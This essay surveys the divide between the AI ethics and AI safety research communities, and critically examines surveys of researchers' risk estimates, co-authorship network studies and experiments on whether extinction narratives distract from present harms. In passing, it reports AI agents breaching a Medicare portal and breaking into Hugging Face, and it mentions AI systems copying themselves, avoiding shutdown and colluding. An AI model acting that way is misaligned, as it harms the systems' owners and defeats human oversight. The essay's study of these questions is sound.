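Alexander has the better argument about capability. Pinker's point about experiments holds up better, because a new drug or weapon, unlike a mathematical proof, has to work in the physical world. But having to run experiments might only slow a system down. Alexander's evidence about growing intelligence also doesn't show that a more intelligent system would want to harm anyone. That requires a separate argument about its goals.

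Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the extermination scene from *AI 2027* and notes that Alexander has put the chance that AI kills everyone at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins (2026) quotes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Robbins points out that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it.

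### Why two camps are too few

At least among the best-known participants, people's fears are a poor guide to the policies they support. Pinker and Alexander disagree sharply about the risk of extinction but roughly agree about what governments should do. Yudkowsky shares Alexander's fear of extinction, but they disagree about whether to ban superintelligence.

Bristow and colleagues make a broader case against dividing the debate into two camps. They list people who fit neither stereotype, including security specialists, open-source developers, people in poorer countries, and "e/acc" supporters, who want AI to develop faster. They find that the political left and right each include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't. They also warn that the stereotypes could become self-fulfilling if people mostly hear about the other camp from its opponents.

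In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) responds to an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal by arguing that the real danger is mundane and that the laboratories' fixation on a "machine god" makes it worse. Korman takes dangerous AI agents seriously but rejects the idea of an AI apocalypse. Laura Weidinger, who led an influential 2021 study of discrimination, misinformation and other harms from language models, supported *Pacing the Frontier* alongside people who fear losing control of AI.

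The two-camps claim has some support, however. Bristow and colleagues accept that the communities differ in values and culture, and think one of their root disagreements is over how likely AI is to escape human control. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas.

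This could mean that sceptics would worry more if they knew the arguments, or that people who find the arguments silly don't bother to learn the vocabulary. Either way, the clusters disagree mainly about what AI will become, which is a much weaker finding than a split over fears, evidence and remedies would be. 78 per cent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

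### What AI researchers say worries them

Most AI researchers have never written an open letter about AI risk. Two large surveys recorded their views, and people on each side of the dispute quote the survey they prefer.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers in mid-2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). About 11 per cent of the 3,718 who answered named malicious use, 10 per cent misuse, 9 per cent misinformation and 7 per cent the impact on jobs. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and 4 per cent named alignment and control. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the result under a headline that includes the answer "Our survey suggests not".

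Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) appear to have found the opposite in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In their 2023 survey for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, they asked for the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, and the average was 16.2 per cent because some people gave much higher figures.

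One person can give both answers. A researcher might be almost certain that criminals will use AI to rob millions of people, and also think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will eventually end human control. This researcher would say 5 per cent when asked for the probability of extinction or disempowerment, but might well say "criminals" when asked for one greatest worry. The researcher could still want precautions against the less likely risk, just as most drivers wear seat belts even though a fatal crash isn't their biggest worry this week.

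The 3 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that researchers are unconcerned about existential risk. By the same reasoning, they would be unconcerned about bias, which under 5 per cent named. The categories also split related worries. Adding "advanced AI", "disempowerment" and unspecified "safety" to existential risk and alignment gives about 12 per cent, though the true share is probably lower because one answer could count under up to three headings. O'Donovan and colleagues do show that existential risk is far more prominent in public debate than in researchers' own lists of worries.

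Researchers' main worries also varied with their expectations of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in all areas). Among those who thought it was inevitable, 5 per cent worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2 per cent about hype. Among those who disagreed, the figures were 1 per cent and 10 per cent.

### Whose survey is better

| | O'Donovan and colleagues | Grace and colleagues |
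|---|---|---|
| When | June to July 2024 | Autumn 2023 |
| Whom they invited | 99,516 authors of AI-related papers in an online archive | About 20,000 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals |
| Payment | None | About $50 |
| Began answering | 7.6% | 15% |
| Reached the end | About 5% | 14% |
| Responses in the analysis | 4,260 | 2,778 |
| Type of question | One greatest worry, in the respondent's own words | Probability of a specified outcome |

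O'Donovan and colleagues invited a wider range of people, including social scientists and researchers in other fields who use AI. Grace and colleagues focused on people who publish in the most prestigious AI venues, which is better for learning what technical specialists think. Their list of venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics, as Margaret Mitchell complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

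In *FAQ*, a defence of the AI Impacts survey, Katja Grace puts the response rate of the rival survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at only 4 per cent. Grace divides the number of responses used in the analysis by the number of invitations, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues count everyone who started the survey. The AI Impacts survey had a higher response rate on either measure.

A low response rate distorts a survey's results most when worried people are more likely to reply. Grace's team tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. They also separately analysed people who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and found that this group's median was also 5 per cent. That is good evidence that committed safety advocates didn't produce the result.

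The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk treated researchers as forecasters and gave them little chance to frame the risks differently. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, declined to take part and told Scientific American that many of the questions were written from a doomer's point of view. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Grace replies that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up.

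Grace also discusses a result that gives reason for caution about the 5 per cent. Researchers in another study gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, before asking for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower. Grace points out that the effect has been found only once, and that it can't easily explain why so many AI researchers answered 10 per cent or more. That seems right. The AI Impacts survey shows that many researchers don't dismiss the risk, but 5 per cent is not a reliable measurement of it.

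Both surveys predate the models of 2026. AI Impacts has since released results from a survey of 1,580 researchers that it ran in 2024. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half of them put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, and that 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. One of the 2023 wordings had already produced a median of 10 per cent, so the new result is not clear evidence of a sharp rise from a median of 5 per cent. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That question was about policy, so the answers can't show how far researchers' estimates of the risk have changed.

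When respondents don't have to choose one worry, they name worries from different camps. Saeri and colleagues asked specialists to rate every risk separately, and the specialists rated weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, concentrated power and false information among the most important.

### What safety leaders think

People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, gave a median probability of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent.

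The median is weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe. Someone who thought the risk was one in ten thousand would probably have chosen another career, and the organisers would have had little reason to invite them. Even a lecture audience can select itself this way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average estimate of 50.5 per cent among people attending a Harvard event on the subject, before the talks began. That is about twice the leaders' estimate, but it doesn't show that the audience knew more about the danger.

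When asked where the field should direct more effort, 43 of the 59 leaders chose the danger that people will use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they leaned slightly towards putting less effort into the danger that AI systems themselves will take over, which is supposed to be the safety camp's defining fear. This is partly because they judged that AI takeover already gets a larger share of the effort. Still, AI Now's researchers would recognise the fear of powerful people using powerful AI.

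### What the worried and the sceptical disagree about

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought 22 people together in 2023 to find out why they disagreed so much about existential risk. The worried participants were AI risk experts, and the sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in prediction contests. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

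The worried group and the sceptics read each other's arguments and discussed them at length. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Neither group had moved far towards the other, so misunderstanding was evidently not the main cause of their disagreement.

The participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether, by 2030, independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. A single test result can't do much to settle the disagreement because the two groups had such different starting points. The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually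 changes and how rarely predictions of catastrophe come true, while the worried group thought it obvious that creating something more intelligent than people would be dangerous.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. These outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe, and with so few participants the exact figures mean little. But many of the sceptics evidently did not think AI was safe. They thought serious harm would take much longer to arrive. Timing is also the main point on which Narayanan and Kapoor differ from *AI 2027*.

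## How far the research communities are separated

The forecasters who disagreed about extinction read each other's arguments, but researchers in AI ethics and AI safety seldom write papers together or discuss each other's ideas in print, according to two studies of their publications. Both studies have weaknesses that make the gap look more precisely measured, and perhaps wider, than it is.

### Who writes papers with whom

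Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance". A language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

A paper counted as "pure" safety if all its matching terms came from the safety list, "pure" ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and "mixed" otherwise. Only 9.5 per cent of papers were mixed. Authors were labelled the same way, using the pooled scores of their papers.

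They then linked any two people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. In this network, 83.1 per cent of links joined two people from the same field. This share measures homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves.

Some links would join people from the same field even if researchers paid no attention to fields. The network contains 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, 2,236 in all. If they chose their co-authors at random, the share of same-field links would be roughly:

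(1,233 ÷ 2,236)² + (1,003 ÷ 2,236)² ≈ 0.51

The measured 83 per cent is far above this baseline, but the pure authors make up less than half of the network. The other 2,328 authors, or 51 per cent, are mixed. Most people who publish repeatedly on these subjects have therefore used terms from both lists, which is hard to reconcile with two isolated communities.

### How the mixed authors were counted

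Roytburg and Miller don't explain how mixed authors are counted in the 83.1 per cent. Their description of the figure as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side can't be right, because a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could not have a joint paper in the collection. Every paper in it contains at least one safety or ethics term, and either kind would make one of the two authors mixed. Among pure authors alone, homophily would therefore be 100 per cent.

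In their other figures, same-field links make up 73.5 per cent of safety authors' links and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' links. For every 100 links between the fields, that implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. The same-field share is then 491 out of 591, or 83.1 per cent, which matches their overall figure. The same sum also reproduces their totals, within rounding, each time they remove some of the best-connected authors. This would be a strange coincidence if mixed authors formed a third category, so the calculation most likely counted each mixed author as either safety or ethics.

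If so, someone with three safety papers and one fairness paper probably counts as a safety researcher, and the 83.1 per cent figure does not reflect much of the work that crosses the divide. It would still be higher than chance, because random mixing would produce between 50 and 66 per cent, regardless of how the calculation divided the mixed authors.

A more serious problem is that the authors' labels and the links between authors come from the same papers. When two people write a safety paper together, the paper links them and also pushes both towards the safety label. For someone with only two papers, it is half the record. The method therefore produces some homophily by itself. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but this doesn't correct the problem. A better check would shuffle the labels on the papers and then work out the authors' labels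 again.

The keywords are also broad. The safety list includes "testing" and "explainability", so an ethics paper about testing a hiring tool might count as mixed. A paper on helping cameras recognise objects in fog might count as pure safety, though it has little to do with the fears that divide the camps. The fields are probably more separate than they would be by chance, but 83.1 per cent is not a reliable measure of how much.

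### How fragile the connections are

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that 88.1 per cent of these chains passed through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. In their abstract, they attribute this to 5 per cent of papers, but their results are for authors.

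In most co-author networks, prolific authors lie on most of the chains that connect other researchers. When Roytburg and Miller assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5 per cent of authors still lay on 86.4 per cent of the chains. With the real labels, the figure was less than two percentage points higher, which is weak evidence that the connection between safety and ethics is especially fragile.

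The fields also look less separated when measured by the distances between authors. A chain of five steps or fewer connected 16.9 per cent of pairs with one author from each field, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels were random. The figure was 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics authors and 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety authors, so an ethics author was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety author than of another ethics author. At seven steps, the gap between the fields was no longer statistically significant.

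### What papers in each field do with the other

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied the content of papers rather than who wrote them. They took 1,775 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, which both began in 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers.

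GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how directly it discusses the other field's positions, and on integration, meaning how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What such a paper does | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Stays within one field and discusses the other little or not at all | About 96% | About 95% |
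| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Puts the concerns of both fields side by side but avoids their disagreements | 24 | 48 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Faces the disagreements and looks for work that serves both fields | 21 | 38 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Tries to discredit the other field's approach | 26 | 6 |

Of the papers, 95.4 per cent were disengaged, 72 coexisted, 59 bridged and 32 confronted. Fewer than one paper in a hundred attacks the other field, which is less conflict than readers who know the dispute from newspapers would expect.

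Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. Some ethics papers argue that fears of losing control assume AI works better than it does, and others argue that talk of extinction obscures present harms. Sixty per cent of safety papers never refer to AI ethics, and most of the rest mention it only superficially. Seventy-five per cent of ethics papers never refer to AI safety.

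The 95.4 per cent figure is easy to overinterpret. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't distinguish a refusal from a paper on an unrelated subject. For example, a paper about why a robot falls over on unfamiliar ground doesn't need to discuss biased hiring. Most papers in any specialised field probably ignore neighbouring fields, and without figures for, say, two branches of medicine, nobody can tell whether 95 per cent is unusual.

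The model's scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores if they found the explanations convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but their scores were no longer independent of the model's.

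Only 100 of the more than 3,300 papers in the disengaged group were checked. If the model misclassified 3 per cent of that group, about 100 more papers would belong in the other three modes, which together contain 163. Disengagement would still be the norm, but the count of 59 bridging papers could be much too low.

The choice of papers affects the results of both studies. Roytburg and Miller left out journals, company reports and preprints, where safety researchers publish much of their work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints but not the online forums where safety researchers argue. They also excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research and is an obvious place for the fields to meet. *What holds AI safety together?* instead selected papers by hand, using forums, reading lists and landmark papers to collect 200 works that practitioners regard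 as central. These works have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, so even the core of AI safety is no longer a small, close-knit group.

### The problems they share

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety both study why AI decisions are hard to explain, whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, how systems cope with unfamiliar data, and how people misuse them. They often have different uses for the answers. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that helps a rejected loan applicant challenge the decision, while a safety researcher may look inside the model to predict and control its behavior.

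The fields connect most directly on human values. About 31 per cent of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged ones. Some bridging papers use a safety method, such as training a model on people's preferences, to address the ethical question of whose preferences should count. Confrontational papers also discuss human values, and often argue that no single target could represent values that people dispute. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers.

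Some problems are easy to miss for researchers who work within only one community. Laura Weidinger's team pointed out in 2021 that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model's predictions against marginalised groups. An engineer who measured only toxicity would record an improvement and miss the bias.

### Why they formed apart

AI ethics and AI safety both took shape in the mid-2010s, but they had different origins. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), AI ethics grew out of long traditions of research on the social effects of algorithms and gained momentum when systems in use began to do visible harm. Its researchers focused mainly on the experiences of affected communities. AI safety began with the problem of making systems follow human intentions, which researchers often stated mathematically, and with arguments about machines that did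 not yet exist.

Each field soon had its own institutions. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists a conference on beneficial AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015, the Centre for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016 and the AI Now Institute in November 2017. In 2018, ethics researchers gained their two conferences and alignment researchers a dedicated online forum, so a new researcher could build a career on either side without meeting anyone from the other.

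*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes AI safety as an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Four activities sustain it: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a computer science student who joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about doing the most good. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums.

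Donors helped the community grow. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, funded organisations, research and media projects through the FTX Future Fund, which closed when his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt. The community continued without his funding, and it now also offers paid residencies to researchers who want to move into the field.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who, by working outside universities, shed academia's burdens and perhaps some of its strengths. They could study superintelligence when few university departments took it seriously. But *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes, in discussing the work of Ahmed and colleagues, that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. If a few respected people make the same mistake, their admirers may repeat it. The paper proposes requiring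 researchers to publish enough of their work for outsiders to check it.

None of this shows that AI safety is the more closed of the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that hardly anyone has done similar research on AI ethics, which has its own conferences, vocabulary and respected figures.

The fields also inherited different ideas about knowledge. *Measuring the Machine* contrasts evaluations that treat a model as an isolated predictor and reduce its performance to a score with evaluations that also consider the people and institutions around it. Two researchers who disagree about this might test the same chatbot and each consider the other's results irrelevant.

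### Gebru and Torres on the origins of AI safety

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres give a far more hostile account of where AI safety came from. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, their followers hope to enhance people with technology, expect machines to overtake them, want to spread through space, try to reason more carefully about doing good, or give great weight to future generations. Many people hold only one or two of these views.

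DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, whose supporters wanted to improve the human stock. Gebru and Torres also argue that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes are still widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that this movement harms marginalised people and centralises power while using the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

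In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces AI's "boosters" and "doomers" to the same bundle of ideologies. This puts people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible in the same group as people who want to ban it. The grouping usefully corrects the view that they are opposites, since both take superintelligence seriously, but its weakness is that the label doesn't show which of the two policies a person supports.

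In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan describes the beliefs grouped under the label as only loosely connected and questions whether the label is informative. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly warn against assuming that all safety researchers are committed to strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most.

Even if the history is correct, bad origins, like bad motives, don't make a warning false. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation and regression, were leading eugenicists, yet auditors now use those methods to detect discrimination. But an idea's origins are still a reason to look for prejudices its supporters have overlooked, such as a habit of ignoring people with little power.

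A more practical part of the critique doesn't depend on where the ideas came from, and someone who fears extinction could make it too. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which extends Gebru and Torres's argument to anti-Black racism, objects that frontier companies write their own rules for handling catastrophic risks without democratic deliberation or consultation with the communities affected.

The critique has probably widened the gap it describes, because few researchers want to work with someone who links their field to eugenics. Few want to work with someone who says their concerns are not existentially serious, either.

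### What researchers say about working together

 

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They recruited most of them through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings both fields together. They sorted the researchers by approach into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative groups, with the normative group mostly concerned with ethical theory. These groups don't correspond exactly to safety and ethics, and 77 of the 93 identified with more than one research area. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less often than sociotechnical or governance researchers did.

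The groups largely agreed on how severe the survey's four scenarios were, which included biased decisions, the erosion of people's skills and human extinction. Governance researchers thought the risks were closer. One interviewee said of the two communities that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same".

The interviews suggest more ordinary obstacles. Studying people takes time and money, and some technical researchers distrust the results. One interviewee said a typical computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to give up a study of people using AI that was estimated to cost $300,000. Some students had advisers who discouraged research on human subjects, and others didn't know whom to ask. Even at the joint conference, one governance researcher felt that safety dominated because its groups "have money and presence".

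People who attend a conference on both subjects are probably more open to collaboration than their colleagues, and those who agreed to an interview may be even more so. Their agreement about severity doesn't establish that the two fields agree as a whole, but it shows that researchers can work apart without disagreeing about what is dangerous.

### Separate communities, connected risks

Training, money, careers and personal dislike can keep researchers apart, but none of them determines how AI causes harm. In the town with the potholes and the ageing bridge, two residents' associations could ignore each other while the same blocked drains damaged both the road and the bridge.

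The boundary also depends on how people define AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a simple definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Under this definition, an audit of a biased hiring tool would be safety research. Many links between the fields would become links within one, which would change the homophily figure even though the risks stayed the same. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field in ways that conflict with this definition.

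Some division of labour is sensible, since an expert on employment law need not also understand how neural networks represent concepts. But problems on the boundary may get too little attention. Among the 163 papers that did not ignore the other field, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six on whether individually safe AI systems remain safe together. Safety researchers worry that such systems might collude, and ethics researchers worry that systems built from the same components might all fail in the same way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected their papers in July 2025, a year before hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face.

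## The argument that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

The distraction claim is a more serious accusation than saying that two research communities ignore each other, which they can do without harm. If it is right, warnings about extinction divert attention and money from the victims of present harms.

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender make this argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and management software that cheats workers out of wages, and they accuse AI laboratories of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to point regulators towards imaginary scenarios. AI executives' meeting with President Joe Biden in the summer of 2023 led to voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender call toothless. Ethan Mollick told Mills that if the panic about AI centres on the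 idea that it will kill everyone, people won't be able to talk about anything else, including how to get companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

The complaint succeeds only if four things are true:

1. Attention and money are limited.
2. What catastrophe gains comes out of what present harms would have had, and not out of something unrelated.
3. The shift changes what people do, such as which laws they pass or which projects they fund.
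4. Present harms deserve the attention more.

The fourth premise is easy to forget. If an official spends an hour on extinction risk instead of wage theft, and the hour does more good that way, the official has not made a mistake, even though the victims of wage theft have lost something.

### How attention might run out

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how the distraction would work. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can't study every danger, and funders have to choose what to support. People also copy one another in deciding what to think about, so a whole society can become preoccupied with one subject.

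This is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't show which subject loses attention. A politician who spends an afternoon on extinction might otherwise have spent it on wrongful arrests, or on farm subsidies. Richards and colleagues expect some of the attention to come from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. That might be a bad trade, but that share of the attention wouldn't come from present AI harms, such as an algorithm refusing someone a loan.

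Two theories from outside AI research help here. One of them, the "finite pool of worry", is about individuals. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) define it as the hypothesis that people have limited emotional resources for worry, so becoming more worried about one threat makes them less worried about others. They also describe a finite pool of attention, in which people who pay more attention to one threat pay less to the rest. Attention to a threat can fall without worry about it falling too. For example, a mother whose child falls ill may stop reading about floods but still think they are just as dangerous.

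COVID-19 gave researchers an unusually good test of whether concern about one threat displaces concern about another, because it suddenly took over the news for reasons unrelated to the climate. Sisco and colleagues tracked worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, people paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. The two worries even tended to rise together, a pattern Sisco (2020) described as "worry begets worry" in an earlier poster on the research.

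Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, found much the same in Britain. They surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three showed no significant change. The fourth, how serious it was for the respondent's own family, fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Over roughly the same period, the share of British tweets that mentioned the climate fell by more than half, from 0.145 to 0.064 per cent. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found that sharing of links about climate change on Facebook in the United States fell by 80 per cent as the virus spread in spring 2020.

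Not all the evidence agrees. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found that tweets about the climate became less fearful and angry when the pandemic was at its worst, and took this as support for a finite pool of worry. But the most anxious people may have stopped tweeting about the climate, which would change the tone even if nobody worried less. A later review, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts.

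On balance, people's attention seems much more limited than their capacity for worry. If so, an extinction scare could reduce how much people read about discrimination without making them care about it less. Worry may also spread more easily between two dangers of AI than between a virus and the weather. Someone who learns that a company lost control of its AI agents has a new reason to distrust its hiring software. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on messages tested with American focus groups. The message that worked across the political divide began with jobs and harm to children and ended with catastrophe.

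The other theory is about institutions. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The rise and fall of social problems*, treat public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete in "public arenas" such as the news media. Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can handle at once. A front page has room for perhaps five stories, however much its readers can worry about. Problems need sustained drama to keep their place, and because the arenas are linked, success in one tends to bring success in others. A few problems reach what *Celebrity status* describes as the top of a hierarchy, activists and professionals keep a larger number alive, and most stay on the margins.

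Extinction has an advantage in this contest because it is more dramatic than an error in a benefits system. The theory therefore supports Mollick's argument better than the finite pool of worry does. But it leaves open whether discrimination and extinction compete for a single place given to AI or whether each helps the other gain attention. For example, journalists who start covering AI because of extinction may go on to write about jobs.

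The two sides can disagree about the same newspaper's coverage because one looks at the share of stories about present harms and the other at the number. Suppose a paper runs 20 stories a month about the dangers of AI, 16 of them about present harms. After an extinction scare it runs 40, half about present harms and half about catastrophe. The share about present harms has fallen from 80 to 50 per cent, which looks like a distraction, but the number has risen from 16 to 20, which looks like a benefit. The number is probably more important to a victim who needs an official to notice the problem, unless officials deal only with the most prominent issue.

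### What headlines about extinction do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they couldn't fit them to the results afterwards.

In each experiment, some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short opening text. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits.

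The three experiments measured different things. The first, in February 2024, asked 3,000 Americans about "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be. In May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons separate questions about likelihood (whether something would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). In June they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

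The existential headlines did make people take existential risk more seriously. The capability rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The distraction claim depends on what the same headlines did to ratings of immediate harms:

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
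| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would pass that test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted P values correct for this.

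Six of the seven effects are positive, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts, though only one is clearly significant. The exception was in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It is also the largest effect in the table on the ten-point scale. Perhaps reading about extinction made other harms seem small by comparison.

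Study 3 didn't repeat the fall. Although it was later and larger, it doesn't settle the matter, because the published figures imply that its estimate of impact was about as uncertain as Study 2's. A rough average of the two estimates is a fall of between 0.15 and 0.2 points, at the edge of what chance could produce. Nationality might also explain part of the difference, since half of the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were. Study 3 does make a large effect unlikely, because its figures are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of its ten-point scales.

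The article's title therefore slightly overstates its evidence. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

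The experiments can't show much about how people divide their attention, because participants can rate both discrimination and extinction nine out of ten without having to choose which to spend limited time campaigning against. Reading five headlines once is also very different from months of coverage. By 2026, readers had seen AI agents break into a real company, so warnings about losing control might affect them differently now.

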